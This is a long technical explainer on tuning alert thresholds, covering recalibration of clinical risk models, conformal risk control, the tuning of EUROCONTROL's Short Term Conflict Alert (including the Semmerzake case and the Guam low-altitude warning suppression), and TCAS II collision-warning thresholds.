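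The correction requires only a local count of patients and a local count of events. Like the earlier calculation for the two wards, it assumes that only the base rate differs, not what patients with or without the event look like. This assumption is often false. Suppose the new ward has healthier patients, but a given set of readings carries the same risk as before. The model then already gives lower predictions on average, and a score of 0.30 still corresponds to a 30% risk. Correcting it to 0.10 would count the difference twice. A hospital can check for this by comparing the average predicted risk with the local event rate. If the model already predicts 2% on average, its base rate needs no correction.

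The two base rates must also be measured per the same unit. In Boulanger's cardiac intensive-care data, an event followed 4.4% of five-minute windows but occurred in 23.4% of stays. A hospital that entered its rate per stay into a model built on windows could raise a predicted risk from 0.17 to 0.58 even if the patients did not really differ.

### Refitting the intercept and the slope

Many risk models are logistic regressions, which add weighted inputs to a constant, the intercept, to get the logarithm of the odds. Changing the intercept raises or lowers every patient's odds by the same factor. Kigo, Kamau and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of a paediatric Smart triage model*, give this formula for the amount to add:

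correction = ln{ [observed rate / (1 − observed rate)] ÷ [mean predicted risk / (1 − mean predicted risk)] }.

Unlike the base-rate correction, this one uses the model's predictions for local patients, so it doesn't adjust twice for a healthier population. The hospital has to know how many patients had the event, but not which ones. When predictions vary widely, the formula gives too small a shift, and fitting the intercept to individual outcomes is more accurate.

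Smart Triage uses nine facts about a sick child, such as temperature and whether a parent is worried, to predict whether the child will need admission, be referred elsewhere or die. It was built in Uganda, where a predicted risk of 0.08 or less meant a non-urgent case and 0.4 or more meant an emergency. Kigo and colleagues tested it at two Kenyan hospitals, Mbagathi and Kiambu, where it overestimated risk. They refitted the intercept and then chose new cut-offs.

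| | Mbagathi, before | Mbagathi, after | Kiambu, before | Kiambu, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −32.888 | −34.393 | −32.888 | −34.201 |
| Lower cut-off | 0.08 | 0.026 | 0.08 | 0.020 |
| Upper cut-off | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.108 |
| Children classed as emergencies | 463 | 458 | 135 | 210 |
| Children classed as non-urgent | 1,049 | 1,331 | 1,337 | 1,166 |
| Children with the outcome, classed as emergencies | 136 of 226 | 135 of 226 | 41 of 112 | 51 of 112 |
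| Children with the outcome, classed as non-urgent | 17 of 226 | 23 of 226 | 21 of 112 | 18 of 112 |

At Mbagathi, the new intercept multiplied every child's odds by 0.22, which converts the old upper cut-off of 0.40 to the new one of 0.13. Because the two cut-offs are equivalent, almost the same number of children counted as emergencies. The old lower cut-off would have become 0.019, but the team chose 0.026, so 282 more children counted as non-urgent, including 6 who had the outcome.

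At Kiambu, the new upper cut-off of 0.108 corresponds to 0.31 on the old scale. It classed 10 more of the sickest children as emergencies, along with 65 more who didn't have the outcome. These changes came entirely from the choice of cut-offs, because a new intercept can't change how the children rank. Kigo and colleagues point out that a clinic may not need new cut-offs if it only wants to know whom to see first.

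Correcting the probabilities but keeping the old cut-offs would be dangerous. At Mbagathi, a child would then have needed an original risk above 0.28, rather than 0.08, to be kept out of the non-urgent group.

An intercept can't fix predictions that are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. The next step is to fit a slope as well:

ln(new odds) = a + b × ln(old odds).

The hospital estimates a and b by logistic regression on local cases, so it must match each patient's outcome to the prediction. A slope b below 1 pulls predictions towards the middle. With a = 0 and b = 0.7, a risk of 0.88 becomes 0.80 and a risk of 0.12 becomes 0.20. At Kiambu, the new intercept seems to have been enough, since a standard statistical test showed no clear mismatch afterwards. At Mbagathi, the same test still showed a mismatch. The calibration slope there was 0.72, where 1 is ideal, and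 the team did not refit it.

Fitting a slope without an intercept can fail badly. To offset a 4.4% event rate, Boulanger trained two neural networks with each positive window weighted about 22 times as heavily as a negative one. This weighting multiplies the predicted odds by about 22, so a window with a true risk of 0.044 gets a prediction of about 0.50. Boulanger then used temperature scaling, which divides the log odds by a fitted constant. But a prediction of 0.50 has log odds of zero, so the division leaves it unchanged. After scaling, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was 0.33 for one network and 0.37 for the other. He now recommends fitting an intercept as well.

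Adjusting a and b can only shift and stretch the scale, so it cannot fix a model that is accurate for low and high risks but wrong in the middle.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that risk never falls as the score rises, not that it follows a straight line. Suppose a hospital sorts 500 local patients by score into five groups of 100, and the groups have 2, 5, 4, 12 and 10 events, from lowest to highest score. The third group has a lower event rate than the second, so the method pools the two at 4.5%. It pools the last two at 11% for the same reason. The recalibrated risks are 2%, 4.5%, 4.5%, 11% and 11%. In practice, the method starts from individual patients and keeps pooling neighbours until the event rate never falls as the score rises.

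Isotonic regression needs more local data than fitting two numbers, because each part of the scale depends on the cases that fall there. With few cases, the fitted curve is a staircase with wide steps. All the patients on one step get the same predicted risk, so a small change in the cut-off can add alerts for all of them at once. The top step may be based on only a handful of patients. Boulanger's system had this problem even with a large dataset. Isotonic regression reduced its average calibration error from about 0.009 to 0.001, but in the highest group it predicted a risk of 0.94 where the observed rate was 0.81.

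Boulanger also tested the system without refitting its calibration. He trained it on admissions from 2008 to 2019 and applied it to patients from 2020 to 2022 at the same hospital. Refitting barely changed how well the system ranked patients, with an AUROC of 0.817 before and 0.815 after, but it reduced the average calibration error from 0.019 to close to zero.

Changing only the intercept might have worked nearly as well. The event rate had risen from 4.4% to 6.0%. If the average prediction had stayed near the old rate, that rise would account for most of the error, and a new intercept would have removed that part with far less risk of fitting noise. Boulanger doesn't report how the two corrections compare.

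### Choosing a new threshold on local cases

A hospital can also leave the scores unchanged and choose a new cut-off directly. It collects local cases with known outcomes, calculates the results at each possible cut-off and picks the one that best meets its aim, such as the lowest total cost or a sensitivity of 90%. It should then check that cut-off on other cases, because the results on the cases used to choose it will look too good. This method works even for scores that aren't probabilities, such as a NEWS2 total.

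The World Health Organization publishes a protocol for setting thresholds in tuberculosis software with local data, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* (2021). An online tool takes the local results and shows, for each cut-off, the accuracy, the number of people wrongly diagnosed or missed, and the cost of follow-up tests. Carnimeo and colleagues call the protocol the most rigorous approach, but they chose a simpler one in Manila because a full study takes time, money and research staff that many programmes lack.

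In Boulanger's system, MedROAD, the choice of threshold made a large difference even though the model's ranking and probabilities were sound. The hard-coded threshold of 0.72 gave an F1 of 0.078, compared with about 0.31 at a threshold of 0.153 derived from patients kept out of training. In one test, only 621 of 160,748 windows reached 0.72, and the system caught 12.9% of the stays in which a patient deteriorated.

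The benefit of recalibrating is harder to judge when a hospital has only a few cases. Cif, Demailly and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous hyperkinetic movement disorders phenotyping*, trained software on videos of 21 adults with movement disorders and 4 healthy people. The software looks for eight kinds of abnormal movement and gives each a probability in every ten-second stretch of video. A rule, such as taking the highest value, combines these probabilities into one score per patient, and a threshold turns the score into "present" or "absent".

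The team then tried the software on 12 children, without retraining it. Specialists picked five children as representative, and the team used their data to choose a combining rule and a threshold for each kind of movement. Among the other seven children, the software found 13 of the 17 movement problems that clinicians had identified, up from 8 before recalibration, while false findings rose from 2 to 5. The whole gain came from two kinds of movement, chorea and athetosis. The software missed all three cases of myoclonus, which consists of brief jerks, both before and after recalibration. Cif and colleagues think it had never learned to recognise the jerks, in which case no threshold would help.

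They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of findings shared by software and clinicians divided by the number made by either. It rose from 0.548 to 0.633. But a typical set of five children brought no benefit. When they repeated the exercise with all 792 possible sets of five, the median index was only 0.51, compared with 0.507 across all 12 children without local fitting. The share of correct decisions was lower with local fitting, averaging 78% over the 792 sets, compared with 81% without it.

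The specialists may have chosen an unusually informative five, as Cif and colleagues suggest, or they may have been lucky. The study also started from a generic threshold of 0.5, not the thresholds fitted to the adults, so it can't show that local thresholds were better than the adult ones.

### Conformal risk control

A cut-off that catches exactly 90% of past events will probably catch a slightly smaller share of future ones, because the hospital chose it to fit past data. Conformal risk control allows for this, with a mathematical guarantee. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) sets out the method for any bounded measure of harm (a "loss") that never increases as the system becomes more cautious. Missed events qualify, because lowering the cut-off can't produce more of them.

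The hospital first chooses the highest average loss it will accept, α, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then calculates the average loss R at each cut-off on n local cases, and picks the highest cut-off for which

[n / (n + 1)] × R + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The term 1/(n + 1) accounts for the worst possible outcome in the next case. To limit missed events to 10%, the hospital needs only the scores of local patients who had the event, and the condition becomes (misses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ 0.10. With 50 such patients, it can accept 4 misses, so it sets the cut-off at the fifth-lowest score. With fewer than 9, even a cut-off with no misses doesn't meet the condition, and the hospital would have to alert for everyone.

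The method guarantees that the expected loss for the next case is at most α. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that this is an average over the calibration cases as well as the next one. If many hospitals each used the method on 50 of their own patients, they would miss no more than 10% of events on average, but some would miss many more. A single hospital's cut-off has about a 43% chance of missing more than 10% in the long run, and its long-run miss rate could easily be anywhere from 3% to 19%.

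The guarantee also requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability (*NL2RCtrl*, 2026). A hospital has no reason to expect this if it borrows another hospital's calibration cases, or if its patients or treatments have changed since it collected its own. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) names this assumption as a limitation of the basic method. A change in the base rate alone does not invalidate the guarantee if the hospital calibrates only on patients who had the event and those patients' characteristics have not changed.

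The basic method doesn't suit measures such as positive predictive value and F1, which can rise or fall as the cut-off drops. For such losses, *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves a weaker guarantee, with an extra error of the order of √(log m / n) for m candidate cut-offs and n cases. With 100 candidates and 500 cases, that is about 0.1, up to a constant factor, which is a lot to add to a target of 0.10. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) links the guarantee to stability, meaning how little the result changes when one case is left out. A hospital with few events is likely to do badly on that measure too.

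### How many local events are enough

Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested six published models on samples of different sizes drawn repeatedly from a large dataset. They recommend at least 100 events, and ideally 200 or more. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites a similar rule of at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without, and preferably more than 250 of each, but finds that simulations tailored to the model are more reliable. Riley and colleagues, in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, also advise against rules of thumb.

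These recommendations mostly concern testing a whole model. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* covers how to estimate measures such as sensitivity precisely when a model is used at a threshold. The 95% margin of error for a sensitivity s is about 1.96 × √[s(1 − s) / number of events]. The table applies this formula to a cut-off with 90% sensitivity.

| Local events | Margin of error | Patients needed at a 7% base rate | Patients needed at a 2% base rate |
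|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±8 points | about 700 | 2,500 |
| 100 | ±6 points | about 1,400 | 5,000 |
| 200 | ±4 points | about 2,900 | 10,000 |
| 500 | ±3 points | about 7,100 | 25,000 |

A ward with 3,000 patients a year and a base rate of 2% would need 20 months to collect 100 events. Even then, a cut-off for 90% sensitivity would depend mainly on the ten or so events with the lowest scores. The hospital can test the cut-off's stability by resampling its own cases with replacement and choosing the cut-off again each time. If the cut-offs vary widely, the hospital has too few events.

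Repeated measurements of one patient don't count as separate cases. Boulanger tested MedROAD on 435,307 windows from only 5,049 patients. When he resampled whole patients rather than windows, the margins of error for AUROC became almost four times as wide. The cut-off for 90% sensitivity was 0.023 in one set of patients and 0.028 in another from the same hospital. Part of that difference may come from retraining the model.

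Estimating fewer numbers is safer when there are few events. Fifty events are enough to fit an intercept that puts the odds within roughly 30% of their true level. If the same events are used to set a threshold for 90% sensitivity, the actual sensitivity could be 8 points higher or lower. Fifty events are probably too few for isotonic regression.

### Which thresholds travel

Most ways of choosing a threshold require each hospital to work out its own, even if the model's probabilities are accurate there. Boulanger concludes that every hospital must do this, but a hospital that bases its threshold on costs need not. Suppose a model gives only four levels of risk, and its probabilities are accurate on two invented wards of 1,000 patients.

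| Predicted risk | Ward A: patients | Ward A: events | Ward B: patients | Ward B: events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 700 | 14 | 800 | 16 |
| 10% | 120 | 12 | 140 | 14 |
| 20% | 80 | 16 | 40 | 8 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 20 | 10 |

The next table shows the lowest level of risk at which each ward would alert, depending on how it chose its threshold.

| Aim | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost, if a miss is as bad as 5 false alerts | 20% | 20% |
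| Sensitivity of at least 60% | 20% | 10% |
| Highest F1 | 50% | 20% |
| As many alerts as possible, up to 200 | 20% | 10% |

Only the cost-based threshold is designed to be the same on both wards. The others depend on how many patients are at each level of risk, so they have to be recalculated for each ward.

A threshold can transfer to a new setting and still give different results there. At 20%, the system catches 72% of events on ward A but only 38% on ward B, where more of the events happen to patients who seemed fairly safe. Alerting at 10% would catch more events on ward B, but each extra true alert would come with nine false ones, and the ward was willing to accept five. If its doctors find 38% too low, they consider a miss worse than they first stated.

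Nobody had fitted MedROAD's constant of 0.72 to any patients. Boulanger presents it as an example of a threshold that fails in a new setting, but its failure is weak evidence about how a well-chosen threshold would perform after such a move.

His test on later patients is more informative because it shows that a model's predicted probabilities can become inaccurate. If the higher event rate caused all of the error, a predicted risk of 0.17 in 2020–2022 meant a true risk of about 0.22. Even a cost-based threshold would then have been too high until someone refitted the model. A hospital can use another hospital's cost ratio if it agrees with that ratio, but it has to check the probabilities on its own patients before using the threshold.

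## Tuning conflict alerts to local air traffic

An air traffic control centre records the path of every aircraft, so it can run a month of past traffic through its alert software repeatedly, with different thresholds each time. Test data is easier to get there than in a hospital, which may wait months for enough patients with known outcomes to test a new threshold.

Short Term Conflict Alert (STCA) is software that warns an air traffic controller when two aircraft are too close or soon will be. It predicts conflicts up to two minutes ahead, and the controller decides how to respond. A separate system in the cockpit warns the pilots. EUROCONTROL, an intergovernmental organisation for air traffic management in Europe, publishes three-part guidelines on how to define, tune and operate STCA.

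### From two radar tracks to an alert

Every few seconds, STCA extends each aircraft's path in a straight line from its current position, height and velocity. It predicts a conflict if two aircraft will be within both a horizontal and a vertical threshold of each other at the same time.

Suppose one aircraft is flying level at 33,000 feet and another is approaching head-on, climbing through 30,500 feet at 1,500 feet a minute. They are 19 nautical miles (NM) apart and closing at 15 NM a minute, and the thresholds are 4 NM horizontally and 700 feet vertically. On their present paths, they will be within 4 NM of each other from 60 to 92 seconds from now, and within 700 feet from 72 to 128 seconds. Short Term Conflict Alert (STCA) therefore predicts a conflict in 72 seconds, when the two periods begin to overlap.

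With a warning time of 90 seconds, the software would alert at once, but with a warning time of 60 seconds it would wait in case the conflict resolved itself. *Reference STCA System* (EUROCONTROL, 2009) describes a typical design that also waits until two or three of the last four or five cycles have predicted the conflict, so that one bad radar reading can't set off an alert. Some versions hold the alert back if an ordinary turn or level-off would still resolve the conflict after everyone has had 50 to 80 seconds to react. If the conflict is imminent, the software skips these delays.

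The controller often has information that the straight-line prediction omits, such as the level to which an aircraft is cleared. The climbing aircraft may be cleared only to 32,000 feet, where it will be a safe 1,000 feet below the other. If the controller has entered that level and STCA uses it, no alert appears. EUROCONTROL estimates that using cleared levels can cut alerts by up to 90%. But if the pilot climbs through 32,000 feet by mistake, STCA can't detect the error until it happens, 60 seconds from now, which leaves 12 seconds before the aircraft are within both thresholds. EUROCONTROL thinks the choice between using and ignoring cleared levels is too finely balanced to recommend either option for every centre.

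### Why each centre needs its own numbers

The reference design comes with suggested ranges for average to busy airspace, which differ between cruising traffic and traffic around major airports.

| | Cruising traffic | Around major airports |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal separation that controllers must keep | 5 NM | 3 NM |
| Horizontal alert threshold | 2.5–4.5 NM | 2–2.75 NM |
| Vertical separation that controllers must keep | 1,000 or 2,000 feet | 1,000 feet |
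| Vertical alert threshold, under the 1,000-foot rule | 500–750 feet | 500–750 feet |
| Warning time | 50–90 seconds | 50–80 seconds |
| Time at which a conflict counts as imminent | 35–50 seconds | 35–50 seconds |

The alert thresholds are lower than the separation that controllers must keep, which reduces unnecessary alerts. Aircraft turn gently and radar tracks wobble, so two aircraft that will pass 6 NM apart can seem for a while to be heading for a much closer pass. A threshold of 5 NM would raise alerts for many pairs that a controller had already separated properly. With a threshold of 4.5 NM, however, two aircraft can pass 4.7 NM apart, in breach of the rule, without any alert.

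A centre usually needs several sets of thresholds because aircraft circling in a holding stack, for example, behave differently from aircraft on an airway. Engineers divide the airspace into volumes, each with a floor and a ceiling, and give each type of volume its own thresholds. They must also decide which thresholds apply when two aircraft are in different volumes. EUROCONTROL (2017), in Part II of the guidelines, advises a centre to estimate how many volumes it will need and then double the figure, or triple it if it has no computer model for testing them.

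These volumes follow local geography and procedures, so a centre can't simply copy a neighbour's. Radar quality and controllers' habits also differ. Using cleared levels makes sense only where controllers routinely type them in. Part I of the guidelines, also from EUROCONTROL (2017), therefore requires an "effective minimum" of nuisance alerts, which depends on local circumstances, and sets no numerical limit.

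### Replaying the traffic

Tuning starts with recordings of local traffic. EUROCONTROL suggests a month of data from a busy period, ideally with some from quiet periods and different kinds of weather. A month may contain hardly any dangerous encounters, so the control centre should also collect recordings of serious incidents over as long a period as possible. It should discard incidents that could no longer happen, for instance because a holding area has moved.

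Next, analysts sort the encounters by whether an alert would have been wanted. There may be tens of thousands, so a program first sets aside the plainly harmless ones. It has data on how each encounter ended, which STCA did not have, and it uses different calculations to avoid repeating STCA's mistakes. Its designers make it err towards treating encounters as serious, and people then examine the ones it picks out. The table shows the categories in Part II, with the share of each that EUROCONTROL suggests STCA should alert for.

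| Encounter | Alert | Required | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft lost separation, or a late manoeuvre prevented it | Necessary | at least 95% | 100% |
| Separation held, but a warning would have been useful | Desirable | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| Resolved without need of an alert, though the controller would understand one | Unnecessary | – | at most 30% |
| Little threat, and an alert would distract | Undesirable | – | at most 1% |
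| Faulty data, or outside the airspace covered | Not used for tuning | – | – |

Another target is that no more than 75% of alerts, and preferably no more than 50%, come from the last three rows. In the terms used for hospital alerts, this is a positive predictive value of at least 25%, and preferably at least 50%.

The low base rate makes the 50% target hard to meet. Suppose a sample has 20 encounters in the first row, 80 in the second and 10,000 in the fourth. A system that exactly met the preferred figures would raise 92 wanted alerts and 100 undesirable ones, so more than half its alerts would be undesirable even without counting the third row.

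The results also depend on who does the sorting. When an aircraft is about to level off safely below another, some organisations want an alert in case it keeps climbing, while a controller who has already given the clearance may find the alert a nuisance. Two centres with identical traffic and thresholds could therefore report quite different nuisance rates. Judging alerts in hindsight is also difficult, since a pair of aircraft may have passed safely only because a controller intervened. For such cases, EUROCONTROL suggests extending the paths the aircraft were on before the avoiding action to see how close they would have come.

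The analysts then run the sorted encounters through an offline copy of STCA, which can process a day of traffic in a few minutes. They count the wanted and unwanted alerts and measure the warning time, which runs from the alert to either the moment of greatest risk or the loss of separation, depending on the centre's definition. They have to allow for sudden manoeuvres. In one of EUROCONTROL's examples, 45 seconds of warning would be adequate, but the dangerous manoeuvre began only 25 seconds before the moment of risk, so the fair standard for that encounter is 25 seconds.

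After each run, the analysts change a threshold for one type of airspace and run the traffic again. Once the results on ordinary traffic are good enough, they try the thresholds on the serious incidents. If the thresholds then need changing, they rerun the ordinary traffic to check that nuisance alerts haven't risen too far. A trial with working controllers follows. The centre has to repeat the tuning as routes and traffic change, and it may need to update its airspace volumes several times a year.

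Radar software sometimes creates two tracks from one aircraft, and STCA then warns of a collision between the two tracks. An engineer could suppress many of these alerts by requiring more radar cycles to confirm each conflict, but with a four-second cycle, requiring four or five could delay a real alert by 20 seconds or more. EUROCONTROL advises centres to write a specific rule for these "split tracks" before tuning the thresholds.

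### Semmerzake

The Belgian military control centre at Semmerzake had a modern STCA system that its controllers frequently switched off. In 2006 the centre and EUROCONTROL, with two outside companies, tried to make it usable. EUROCONTROL (2009) reports the results in *Optimisation of STCA for ATCC Semmerzake*.

Military pilots deliberately fly close together in formation and in practice dogfights, which is what STCA is meant to prevent. They also turn sharply in aerobatic areas right beside civil airways. The centre's radar showed many aircraft that did not transmit their height. STCA treated these as if they could be at any height, so one flying low could set off an alert with an airliner far above it. The system predicted conflicts up to five minutes ahead, although EUROCONTROL regards two minutes as the longest reliable prediction from radar data alone, and perhaps too long for aircraft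 that manoeuvre this much.

The team had 71 minutes of recordings. About half came from moments the centre had picked out as troublesome, and the rest from an exercise in which two F-16s re-enacted known problems. With the original thresholds of 5 NM, 1,000 feet and 300 seconds, a model of the system produced 339 alerts, or one every 13 seconds. Ordinary traffic would presumably have produced fewer.

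Of these alerts, 35 were for aircraft flying in formation and 33 were for split tracks, and the team wrote a rule for each type. The split-track rule suppresses an alert if a new track appears within 2 NM of another and the two have the same identity code or at least one has no code. The formation rule gives a pair of aircraft a weight for each of five features (codes, distance, heading, speed and height), multiplies the weights, and suppresses the alert if the product is at least 1. A pair can still count as a formation if one feature looks slightly wrong, for example during a turn. Together the rules removed all 35 formation alerts and all but one of the split-track alerts, but no alerts between other aircraft. EUROCONTROL concludes that the rules are very unlikely to suppress a wanted alert.

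With these weights, the rule could mistake unrelated aircraft for a formation. For two aircraft with unrelated codes, 2.5 NM apart horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically, with nearly the same heading and speed, the weights are 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 1.4 and 1.6. These multiply to 1.27, so the rule treats the pair as a formation. A military transport flying below an airliner could fit that description. With the recommended values, a single match silences alerts for as long as the software keeps comparing the pair, so it would give no warning if one aircraft then descended towards the other. A companion hazard study recommended adding logic to recognise when a formation has ended.

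With both rules in place, the team turned to the thresholds. The table shows some of the runs.

| Run | Both heights known | One height missing | Alerts, both known | Alerts, one missing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original thresholds | 5 NM, 300 s | same | 61 | 92 | 153 |
| Shorter look-ahead | 5 NM, 120 s | same | 28 | 58 | 86 |
| Tightest general thresholds | 4 NM, 60 s | same | 10 | 33 | 43 |
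| Separate thresholds for missing heights | 4.5 NM, 100 s | 3 NM, 65 s | 19 | 27 | 46 |
| Thresholds by airspace, plus height rule | 3–4.5 NM, 45–100 s | 2.4–3 NM, 45–80 s | 11 | 14 | 25 |

The first row shows 153 alerts, but it should match the earlier count of 267 alerts outside formations and split tracks. EUROCONTROL doesn't explain the difference. The later runs can still be compared with one another.

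Cutting the look-ahead time from five minutes to two and slightly reducing the vertical threshold removed 44% of the alerts. For the last run, the team divided the airspace into four types: the inside of the aerobatic areas, their edges, the airways, and everything below 4,500 feet. They set separate thresholds for each of the ten possible pairings. An aircraft deep inside an aerobatic area got a short warning time against traffic on the airway, since it would probably turn back, while one near the edge got a longer time.

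These changes reduced the total from 46 alerts to 25. The thresholds and the new areas accounted for only 8 of the 21 alerts removed, and a new rule about height accounted for the other 13. If an aircraft doesn't transmit its height, flies slower than 240 knots and has either no code or one of certain codes, the software now assumes that it is below 9,000 feet, or below 4,500 feet for one block of codes. Controllers had already been making this inference by eye. As with MYCIN's cholera patient, the rule set at Semmerzake lacked a piece of knowledge that better thresholds could not adequately replace.

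The team judged all 21 lost alerts to be unwanted. Of the 25 that remained, 7 were wanted, so the share of wanted alerts rose from 15% to 28%. That would just meet the required standard in the later guidelines but fall well short of the preferred one. The team thought two further rules would remove 7 more unwanted alerts. One would give a formation's second aircraft the height of its leader, and the other would ignore pairs on training flights in set areas. If both rules worked, 39% of alerts would be wanted. The team had no remedy for the remaining 11 unwanted alerts.

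The system is meant to alert controllers to conflicts like one in the F-16 exercise. A fighter was due to cross a civil airway at 16,000 feet. The military controller moved it up to 17,000 feet to avoid a conflict, but the civil controller, trying to avoid the same conflict, moved the other traffic up to 17,000 feet too. The military controller eventually turned the fighter away.

The evidence for the new thresholds is thin. The team began separating wanted alerts from unwanted ones only after it had cut the total from 153 to 46, so the earlier cuts may have removed some wanted alerts. It reported the number of alerts but not how much warning they gave, which a shorter look-ahead time is bound to affect. It also tested the changes on the same 71 minutes of data it had used to devise them. EUROCONTROL calls the final thresholds an initial guess, recommends testing on more recordings, and warns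 other centres not to adopt the solutions without a similar analysis of their own.

### Searching for the best trade-offs

Adjusting one threshold at a time is slow and can miss combinations that work well together. In *Multiobjective Optimization of Safety Related Systems* (2006), Richard Everson and Jonathan Fieldsend proposed an automatic search for every configuration that no other beats by giving both more wanted alerts and fewer nuisance alerts. Searching for a single best configuration would have required them to decide in advance how many nuisance alerts one wanted alert is worth.

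The four invented configurations below show the idea. Each has gone through the same recordings, which include 100 encounters that deserve an alert.

| Configuration | Wanted alerts | Nuisance alerts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 400 |
| B | 95 | 250 |
| C | 94 | 300 |
| D | 85 | 120 |

C is a poor choice because B gives more wanted alerts and fewer nuisance alerts. A, B and D are all defensible. An evolutionary search keeps a collection of such configurations, randomly changes one of them, and replays the traffic to test the new version. If nothing in the collection beats the new version, the search adds it and removes any that it beats. After many rounds, the remaining configurations form a curve, from those that give more of both kinds of alert to those that give fewer of both.

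Someone still has to pick a point on the curve, but they can now see the trade-off. Moving from D to B adds 13 nuisance alerts for each extra wanted one, and moving from B to A adds 50. Everson and Fieldsend found configurations that improved on the hand-tuned one in use. They also ran a version with warning time as a third aim, which matters because a system can score well on the other two by alerting too late to help.

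When thousands of configurations are tested on one set of recordings, some of the best scores will be due to luck. A configuration that catches 95% of wanted encounters in the long run has about a 4% chance of catching at least 99 in any sample of 100. Among thousands of configurations, even closely related ones, a few will probably do that well by chance. Everson and Fieldsend resampled their data to show how uncertain the curve was. Resampling shows the effect of having few encounters, but not the effect of a new route or season. To measure that, a centre needs recordings that were not used in the tuning.

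EUROCONTROL's procedure offers only partial protection. Analysts adjust any thresholds that fail on the serious incidents and try again, so the incidents become part of the tuning data and are not an independent test. The first test on new traffic is the trial with controllers, and a few weeks of live traffic may not include a single serious conflict.

### Tuning for quiet

Controllers, like nurses with bedside monitors, face far more nuisance alerts than real emergencies, so most of the pressure to change the thresholds is for fewer alerts. Alert fatigue justifies some reduction, and at Semmerzake controllers had often switched the system off. But EUROCONTROL ranks reducing nuisance alerts below giving adequate warning of every conflict. Its guidelines allow a centre to suppress alerts in set volumes of airspace or for individual flights, provided all the controllers concerned know about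 it.

On the island of Guam, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) went much further with a related system, Minimum Safe Altitude Warning, which alerts controllers when an aircraft is dangerously low. The system had been producing many nuisance alerts, so the FAA changed its software to suppress every warning within 54 NM. Because the system's range was 55 NM, warnings remained possible only in a ring 1 NM wide, about 4% of the original area. The FAA noted the restriction in a 1995 evaluation, but it stayed in place.

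On 6 August 1997, Korean Air Flight 801 flew into a hill about three miles short of Guam's runway, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in its 2000 report that the low-altitude warning system, working as first intended, would have alerted the controller 64 seconds before impact. That would probably have been enough time to warn the crew. The Board attributed the accident mainly to the captain's poor execution of the approach and the other crew members' failure to challenge him, and named the FAA's restriction of the warning system as a contributing factor.

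A monthly count of alerts, which EUROCONTROL recommends, would not have exposed the problem at Guam, because the restriction was meant to keep that count low. EUROCONTROL also advises centres to examine every serious event, whether or not it set off an alert. That check can find a missing warning, but only after an aircraft has been in danger. A centre can find one sooner by replaying old incidents each time it changes a threshold or suppresses alerts in part of its airspace.

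## Aircraft collision warnings: from hand-set rules to an optimised table

If a controller misses a conflict, the last protection is a system on board the aircraft that tells the pilots to climb or descend. Large airliners carry TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which works independently of air traffic control. TCAS II uses one set of thresholds worldwide, which change only with altitude, whereas STCA's thresholds differ between control centres. Its successor, ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), replaces most of the rules with a table of costs that a computer works out in advance, though people still choose some of the most important numbers.

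### From two aircraft to an instruction

TCAS II sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with the aircraft's altitude. It calculates the distance from the delay in the reply. The system can then issue two kinds of advice. A traffic advisory ("Traffic, traffic") prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. A resolution advisory tells them how to adjust their vertical speed, for example to descend at 1,500 feet a minute. Resolution advisories take priority over the controller's instructions.

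The rules measure danger mainly in time. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) credits this idea to John Morrel, an American scientist who proposed it in 1956. A military jet 5 NM away leaves much less time to react than a light aircraft at the same distance, so any fixed distance would be too short for one or too long for the other. An FAA booklet hosted by SKYbrary, an aviation-safety website, gives the two calculations:

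time to closest approach = distance ÷ closing speed

time to equal height = height difference ÷ vertical closing speed

TCAS II issues an advisory when the time to closest approach and the time to reach the same altitude both fall below their thresholds. Time alone is a poor guide when aircraft converge slowly. Two aircraft closing at 20 knots could be only 850 feet apart 25 seconds before they meet. The rules therefore also treat an aircraft as close if it is within a fixed distance, whatever its speed, and apply a similar fixed limit to height.

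| Own altitude (feet) | Traffic advisory: time | Traffic advisory: distance | Resolution advisory: time | Resolution advisory: distance | Resolution advisory: height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 above ground | 20 s | 0.30 NM | none | none | none |
| 1,000–2,350 above ground | 25 s | 0.33 NM | 15 s | 0.20 NM | 600 feet |
| 2,350–5,000 | 30 s | 0.48 NM | 20 s | 0.35 NM | 600 feet |
| 5,000–10,000 | 40 s | 0.75 NM | 25 s | 0.55 NM | 600 feet |
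| 10,000–20,000 | 45 s | 1.00 NM | 30 s | 0.80 NM | 600 feet |
| 20,000–42,000 | 48 s | 1.30 NM | 35 s | 1.10 NM | 700 feet |
| Above 42,000 | 48 s | 1.30 NM | 35 s | 1.10 NM | 800 feet |

Suppose an airliner is climbing through 8,000 feet at 500 feet a minute. Another aircraft is 6 NM ahead and 1,500 feet higher, descending at 1,500 feet a minute, and the two are closing at 480 knots. The time to closest approach is 6 ÷ 480 hours, or 45 seconds. The vertical closing speed is 2,000 feet a minute, so the time to equal height is also 45 seconds, and the aircraft are on course to collide. Five seconds later, both times have fallen to 40 seconds and the traffic advisory sounds. After another 15 seconds, both times are down to 25 seconds, the aircraft are 3.3 NM apart, and TCAS II has to choose an instruction.

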